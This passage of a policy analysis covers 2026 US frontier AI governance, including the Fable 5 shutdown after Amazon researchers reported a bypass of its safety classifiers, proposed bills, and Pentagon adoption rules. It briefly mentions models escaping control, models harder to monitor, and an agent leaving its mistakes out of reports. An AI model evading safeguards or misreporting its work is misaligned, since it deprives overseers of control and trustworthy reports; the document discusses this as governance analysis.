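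The argument doesn't apply to the rest of the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can contest the result. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, points to export controls on encryption as a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths above which a product needed a licence, so a company could look up whether its software was covered without learning anything about the government's methods of breaking codes. De Mooy similarly wants the government to publish the categories of AI ability that trigger a review, along with yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what outcome.

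British practice suggests that an agency can report results on hacking without giving away the test. UK AISI has outlined the design of its Last Ones and Zero Energy networks and published the scores of named models and the tests' main weaknesses, but withheld details that an attacker or a developer could exploit. This falls well short of publishing a threshold, which the institute doesn't set.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the White House on different grounds. It argues that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review is useful because it gives the government a head start on new attack and defence capabilities. If so, the review was never meant to reassure the public, and it is a mistake to criticise it for failing to do so. But the label "covered frontier model" then means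 only that the government would like to see the model early. Companies could still tell customers that a model had completed a federal security review, as De Mooy points out, and customers would not know how little that might mean.

### The NSA's two roles

Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold, and the NSA helps run the benchmark that shows which models are above it. Many regulators combine these roles. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, sets the requirements for new medicines and decides which medicines meet them. But it publishes the requirements, and a company that disagrees with a decision can go to court. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has mislabelled its model can't sue under the order.

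De Mooy proposes a written explanation of each decision, an appeal to another government authority and a defined way out of any restriction. The order's defenders can reply that these protections suit a decision to ban a product, that the "covered" label bans nothing, and that the director must consult other officials first. That reply is sound if the label has no other consequences, but weaker if Wilson Sonsini is right that a covered model is a strong candidate for export controls, because a classified judgement would then be a step towards a binding restriction.

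The NSA also has its own interest in seeing strong hacking models early, because it conducts cyber operations as well as defending against them. A low threshold would give it more models to review. This is a reason for someone outside the agency to see how it sets the threshold, even though it may set it well. Congress's intelligence committees could do this in private without weakening the case for classification.

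### Who becomes a trusted partner?

The order contains no eligibility test for partners. It gives a purpose for choosing them, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The benefit to partners can be large. If only one of two competing security firms has a covered model, that firm can find flaws in a client's network that the other would miss, for as long as partners have exclusive access. De Mooy calls the list of approved organisations "the least examined and potentially the most consequential feature of the process", and thinks that researchers and small firms will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

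Homeland Security News Wire raises a concern about cronyism. Nobody can show that the concern is unfounded, because the government has published neither the list nor the criteria. The developer's role in the selection offers some protection, because developers want partners who will find real problems and not leak the model. But developers also have commercial reasons to favour their large customers. Publishing the criteria would pose little security risk. There is a better case for keeping the names private, because listing hospitals with early access might make them targets for thieves.

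### How voluntary is voluntary review?

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. BGR reported that the industry feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. De Mooy argues that the process already relied on government pressure in the weeks after the order, with laboratories "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". The US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June gave companies a reason to think so.

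The administration's position is that review is voluntary, and the text of the order leaves the decision to the company. De Mooy agrees on the narrow legal point, since an executive order can't create a licensing regime unless Congress has already granted the power. But the clause applies only to section 3 and doesn't limit the government's other powers. A developer that declined a review would still be subject to export controls and might want federal contracts. The treatment of a company that declined would show whether review is voluntary in practice, but the public may not find out that one has declined if participation stays confidential.

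The secrecy also makes review less predictable for companies that cooperate. Under Step 3, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only once the model exists, and by then it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. De Mooy wants a developer to be able to predict whether its model will be covered before training finishes.

### What Congress could put in its place

The usual way to make coverage predictable is a threshold based on computing power, which a company can calculate in advance. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it to succeed a draft they had circulated in June. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to publish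 transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. The bill would also create a top tier for the very largest companies and give the government an emergency power to act.

The computing threshold has well-known weaknesses. De Mooy notes that developers can plan a training run to stay just under it, that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power, and that further training can change what a model does while using too little computing power to cross the threshold. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came from this kind of further training. The threshold is more useful for deciding which developers to look at than for measuring danger.

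The FRONTIER Act aims to make companies' own work visible and does not have government testers review each model before release. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July 22 text from Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

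Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, uses almost the same figures for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Evaluators registered with the department would review developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

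The threshold that determines which risks a company must plan for under the FRONTIER Act becomes, in Anthropic's draft, the minimum the government must prove before it can stop anything. Baker Botts points out that no incident so far has come near it. A test result like the one on Zero Energy would be hard to turn into proof of a billion-dollar loss in the near term. Unlike the June order, the draft provides a public standard and a judge. It would also protect Anthropic from sudden restrictions like the one it faced in June. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws.

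On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, place independent evaluators inside companies, and require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Rules on internal use would close a gap by covering tests like the one that led to the Medicare breach.

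The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is the closest to a compulsory version of the June order. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company could generally release the model only after adopting the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, a default De Mooy had asked for. Gottheimer thinks private testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace the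 government.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote the proposal that differs most from the classified threshold. Targeted News Service carries his November 17 announcement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes public hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, with full access to models and facilities. Defence contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

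Kelly bases the levels on how the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities and health authorities sort laboratories that handle pathogens. The comparison is imperfect because a virus has roughly the same properties in any laboratory, while a model can become more dangerous when someone adds better tools or trains it further. A company might therefore have to move a model up a level after release. But the levels show how the government could publish a standard and keep the tests behind it secret. The paper does not state whether examiners could stop a release.

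| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | NSA director, in secret | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress sets the duties; large developers write their own safety frameworks | Independent auditors, once a year | Emergency power |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Congress sets the harm thresholds; developers write their own safety plans | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce Department, through a judge |
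| American AI Security Act, November | Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | NSA | Yes, unless the review runs late |
| Kelly's framework, November | Federal agencies, in public | Federal examiners inside companies | Not stated |

The main disagreement is over the second column. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft fall short of this, because auditors would mostly check a developer against a plan it wrote itself. Kelly's paper and the bill from Gottheimer and Lawler come closer, though the bill would leave much of the detail to an agency whose methods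 are secret.

Senators are working on other versions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In September Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was preparing a bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, and Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The June order, by contrast, focuses on hacking.

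None of this is law, and passing it would be difficult even after the Democrats' victory in November, which will give them 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all vote together, a bill needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, but that getting enough for an override could mean weakening the rules until they are of little use. He expects more from narrower measures with support in both parties, such as mandatory incident reporting, and from attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

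## What happened when Washington restricted American models in 2026?

Anthropic imposed the year's first restriction itself when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability. By the end of September, the US government had stepped in three times. It barred foreigners from two later Anthropic models, got OpenAI to limit a launch to approved customers, and asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American testers had finished. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so officials relied on export controls in the first case and on requests in the other two.

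### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. It expected similar hacking ability to spread soon to less careful developers, and wanted the owners of important software to find and repair its flaws first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

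Anthropic planned to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous answers, try them on a less capable model, and eventually offer "Mythos-class" models widely. The first one offered widely, Fable 5, came two months later.

In the meantime the list of users grew quickly, partly because foreign governments and companies wanted to check their own software. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the US administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had submitted, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news reports identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which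 said there was no basis for linking it with China.

The episode damaged Anthropic's standing with national security officials. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. So officials already had doubts about how Anthropic was sharing its models when the jailbreak set off the June crisis.

### From launch to shutdown

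On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The government knew in advance that Anthropic would release Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld of Reuters that the company had tested the model with the government and received its approval. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. The second account is more plausible, since the executive order Trump had signed a week earlier gave officials no power to approve or refuse a release.

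Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud provider, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

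Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited only a "national security threat". Trump's adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to act and the administration then reluctantly imposed controls, according to Fortune (2026).

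Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Its main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's report). That covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

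The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it shut both down for everyone, including Americans, at about 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody |
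| June 26 | Nobody | US organisations that the government approved |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | US organisations that the government approved |

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking officials to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled for several days. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). In the same letter, he also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026). *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) puts the number of partner organisations at about 100, including government agencies.

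The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than software meant to stop unknown ones.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 did not go back to all its earlier users. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, even with the controls lifted, it went only to US organisations the federal government had approved.

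### What each side said the evidence was

Officials gave two reasons for the directive. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. In conversation, officials cited the Amazon finding, which they maintained unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The first reason would apply to almost any publicly sold model that is strong at hacking, while the second concerned a fault in one product that Anthropic could try to repair.

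Anthropic disputed the second reason within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow" bypass. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It said the flaws described in the report were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry.

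Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had received the kind of help that defenders ordinarily need. Hers is the closest thing to an outside review of the report, though Anthropic invited her to read it.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that a technical report could settle. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarising press accounts, describes a bypass that enabled abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic described flaws that were already known. Its account also changed slightly between June 12, when it mentioned only the flaws, and June 30, when its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Fable 5 had in one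 case written code showing how to exploit one.

By then Anthropic had run a comparison and reported that several models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker no advantage over tools already on sale. But Anthropic did not explain how it ran the comparison, and a flaw is much easier to find when the tester already knows the file contains one.

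Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only a buffer zone around the dangerous material. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them reaches ordinary security work, well short of a usable attack. It had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The reasoning is sound, but an official who is told that safeguards have failed can't easily know how much further the failure goes. One administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as threats because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. That official was judging the models' underlying capabilities, and the weakness of the Amazon examples only partly reassures someone worried about those.

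Officials also criticised Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" and that the crisis would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Sacks denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

Most of the evidence outsiders would need to choose between these accounts was never published. Amazon and the government kept the report private, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials. The government published no technical assessment of the bypass and no standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. The first letter became public because Bloomberg obtained and printed it. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI published no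 such finding, so the strongest official support for Anthropic's position is known only from Anthropic's own account.

### Why using a chatbot might count as an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This is much faster than adding an item to the published control lists. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert cited by teiss, a security news site that carried a longer version of Freifeld's report, said that Commerce had never used the clause before.

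American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. If a firm in Texas lets an Indian engineer on a work visa read controlled source code, the law counts this as an export to India, because the engineer could carry the knowledge home. This rule is why a letter about exports could cover a foreign customer in Chicago or a foreign researcher at Anthropic's office. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign.

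A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the main legal doubt is whether a customer of a hosted model receives either. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The user types a request and gets an answer. The bureau wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and its regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, from deemed exports. Mayer Brown adds that three bureau opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, did not treat the use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

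The government's best response is probably distillation. If a model's answers can be used to transfer its ability to another model, access to those answers starts to look like access to the technology. The essay's counterargument is that people can also work back from object code to source code, yet the law still doesn't treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as a release. The September advisory on Chinese distillation has since strengthened the government's factual case. But that concern is about a few companies in one country, and it doesn't explain why a lawyer in Canada would need a licence.

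The directive's reach raises a second problem. The military-intelligence rule applies to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with court decisions that protect published code as speech.

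In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, and a ruling might have settled some of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for the case, but the government could still try the same legal theory on another model. Any company that sells AI through the cloud has to consider that possibility, although Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which Commerce cared only about the hacking abilities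 of these particular models.

### What it took to lift the controls

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, so by its own account it made the product worse for customers to stop something that wasn't a serious threat. That may well have been a reasonable trade for getting the model back.

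The other terms were about the relationship between the company and the state. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. On social media he described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes:

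- earlier government access to its strongest models and to their safeguards, with company staff to help the testers;
- quick notice to officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- computing power for government testing and research.

Most of this goes further than the June 2 order asked of developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. A common scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on June 12. It might not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about the first criterion and the scale would apply to the drafting companies' own products.

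### GPT-5.6 and approved customers

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It limited them to a preview at the government's request, writing that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes more control than that wording suggests, reporting for AP that only customers the administration had approved could use Sol.

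OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, saying it did not believe "this kind of government access process" should become the long-term default. It called the preview a step towards wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the staggered launch was "bad news" and that the company had planned a broader one.

The preview lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026), reporting the general launch on July 9, said about 20 partners had taken part. During the preview, CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. Officials were concerned about Sol's abilities in programming and biology as well as hacking, the subject of the benchmark in the June order. The government did not publish CAISI's findings or say which result persuaded it to allow the general launch.

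Thirteen days is well within the 30 that the order allows for a review. The process also disrupted customers less than the Fable case did, because nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 and then lost access overnight. But OpenAI had to accept the arrangement in June, before officials had finished writing the order's procedure.

The White House said on June 26 that it was still collaborating with frontier laboratories, and it formally still treated review as voluntary. Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary". Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Someone else familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to cross the White House.

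That description fits late June fairly well. OpenAI received a request, not an order, but it had just seen a competitor receive an order within hours of failing to satisfy a request. Its consent is therefore poor evidence that a company could safely refuse. OpenAI may also have seen good reasons to let officials look first, since it had supported a larger role for CAISI.

### Allies

The June 12 directive made no exception for allies, so a British bank and a Japanese ministry counted as foreign persons, as did a Russian spy agency. Foreign members of Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, and the June 26 approvals covered only American organisations. At the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. Those partners kept access to Anthropic's other models, which the directive did not cover.

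Britain felt the change sharply because it had helped test the models. A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another peer replied that the White House had gone from no AI regulation "to 100% control". The minister pointed to £1.6 billion of spending on British AI companies and hardware, but that money would take years to produce a replacement for a model like Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, described a broader shift in which decisions about who may use the best models were quietly moving out of open political debate.

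The British government had access to Mythos 5, which UK AISI was testing in late July. Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to American organisations only, and UK AISI did not have access beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

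On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic did not give UK AISI a reason.

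Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official presenting the request as routine: "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This could be strictly true. UK AISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, but American agencies may have tested them first. British testers can accept going second if their turn comes before the launch, but they never got a turn with Mythos 5.1.

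The reasoning resembles Glasswing's, since in both cases defenders get the model before potential attackers. But it is weaker when applied to a government testing institute. UK AISI is a close partner that already tests models jointly with CAISI, and Anthropic had used its testers to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Excluding the institute delays a leak that was never very likely, and gives up a second opinion that American companies would also have received.

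The policy changed within three weeks. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, credits lobbying by Narayan, who also credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The report doesn't give the terms, such as how long American agencies may take before UK AISI gets access. UK AISI did test a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the kind of model it had missed in September, before Anthropic released it in November. Asked how durable the agreement was, Narayan told Bloomberg, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear ..."

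## How do security agencies weigh the risks of using these models themselves?

The NSA helps decide which models are dangerous, and it also uses models itself, as do the rest of the Pentagon and the other American intelligence agencies. As users, they have different concerns from a regulator's. A model sorting intercepted messages might overlook an important one. A foreign service might steal the model or tamper with it, and the company that built it might refuse some kinds of work or switch it off. A rival might also put better models to use sooner.

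More testing reduces the danger of errors and tampering, but it takes time that rivals can use to get ahead. In 2026 American officials mostly put speed ahead of further testing.

### Accepting "imperfect alignment"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk and applied the judgement to every use. But poor alignment is far more dangerous in a model that helps choose targets, where it could get the wrong people killed, than in one that drafts maintenance schedules.

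Hegseth told the department's AI office to get new models to troops within 30 days of public release, and made that speed a primary criterion for buying them. One project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

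Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the blockers he wanted to remove. His own list of blockers includes "test and evaluation and certification", which matters more for reliability. Reducing testing would leave the department with less information about the risk it has accepted.

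The case for speed is still serious. Models improve every few months, so an army that takes two years to certify one will fight with one several generations old. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, he argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That is good evidence for buying cheap drones quickly, but weaker evidence for rushing out language models, since people still fly most of those drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a goal for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027.

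### The four pillars of NSPM-11

On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", but Klare had read it together with the June 2 order as a turn towards caution. The memorandum's text gives some support to both readings.

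Trump organised the policy under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to adoption and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". They should use commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission requires. They must test systems rigorously and ensure they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain answerable for compliance.

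Assurance includes steerability, the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues the objectives it has been given, and controllability, the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Suppose analysts use an agent to search satellite images for missile launchers. If the agent is steerable, they can get it to look for launchers and ignore fuel trucks. Controllability lets them notice if it starts marking school buses as launchers, and stop it.

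Under the memorandum's definitions, a model that pursues its objectives well but leaves its mistakes out of its reports is steerable but hard to control. UK AISI's finding that new models are becoming harder to monitor therefore suggests that they are also becoming harder to control in this sense. The controllability requirement comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in Trump's executive orders, although he presents it as a desirable product quality and doesn't name the danger. The definitions set no minimum, so a system with very weak monitoring could arguably qualify until the agencies agree on tests.

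### Who can switch it off?

Agencies must also ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump's requirement covers both companies and enemies, which makes sense because a commander whose software stops working in the middle of an operation has the same problem whoever stopped it.

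Agencies can try to stop a supplier from switching off a model "through contractual clauses or other means", but a contract only forbids the supplier from doing so. Whether the supplier is able to depends mostly on where the model runs. It can't turn off a copy on a classified network that it can't reach, but if an agency sends its requests to the supplier's own servers, the supplier can cut it off in minutes, whatever the contract says. The government can also cause a service to disappear, as it did with Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the memorandum.

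Trump backed the policy by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to meet its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They can grant exceptions of up to one year for reasons such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

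The memorandum doesn't define a "pattern of conduct", so a supplier that lobbies openly for limits on military AI can't tell from the text whether it is at risk.

### Which of the 2024 prohibitions remain?

NSPM-11 replaced both National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, but his memorandum came with a governance framework that banned some uses and required risk assessments, realistic testing and trained human overseers for other high-impact uses.

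| Forbidden by the 2024 framework | Position under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Suppressing free speech | Still forbidden, as censorship |
| Tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights | No specific ban, but a general duty to respect the Constitution |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity or political views from biometric data alone | No specific ban |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and human oversight | No specific ban, but a general duty to test systems |
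| Taking humans out of the president's decisions on nuclear weapons | No specific ban |
| No equivalent | New ban on embedding ideological bias |

Agencies still cannot do everything in the left-hand column. The Constitution forbids some of it, and Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in the president's nuclear decisions. Trump also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore some of the old rules. But an inspector can check compliance with a specific ban much more easily than with a general duty to obey the law.

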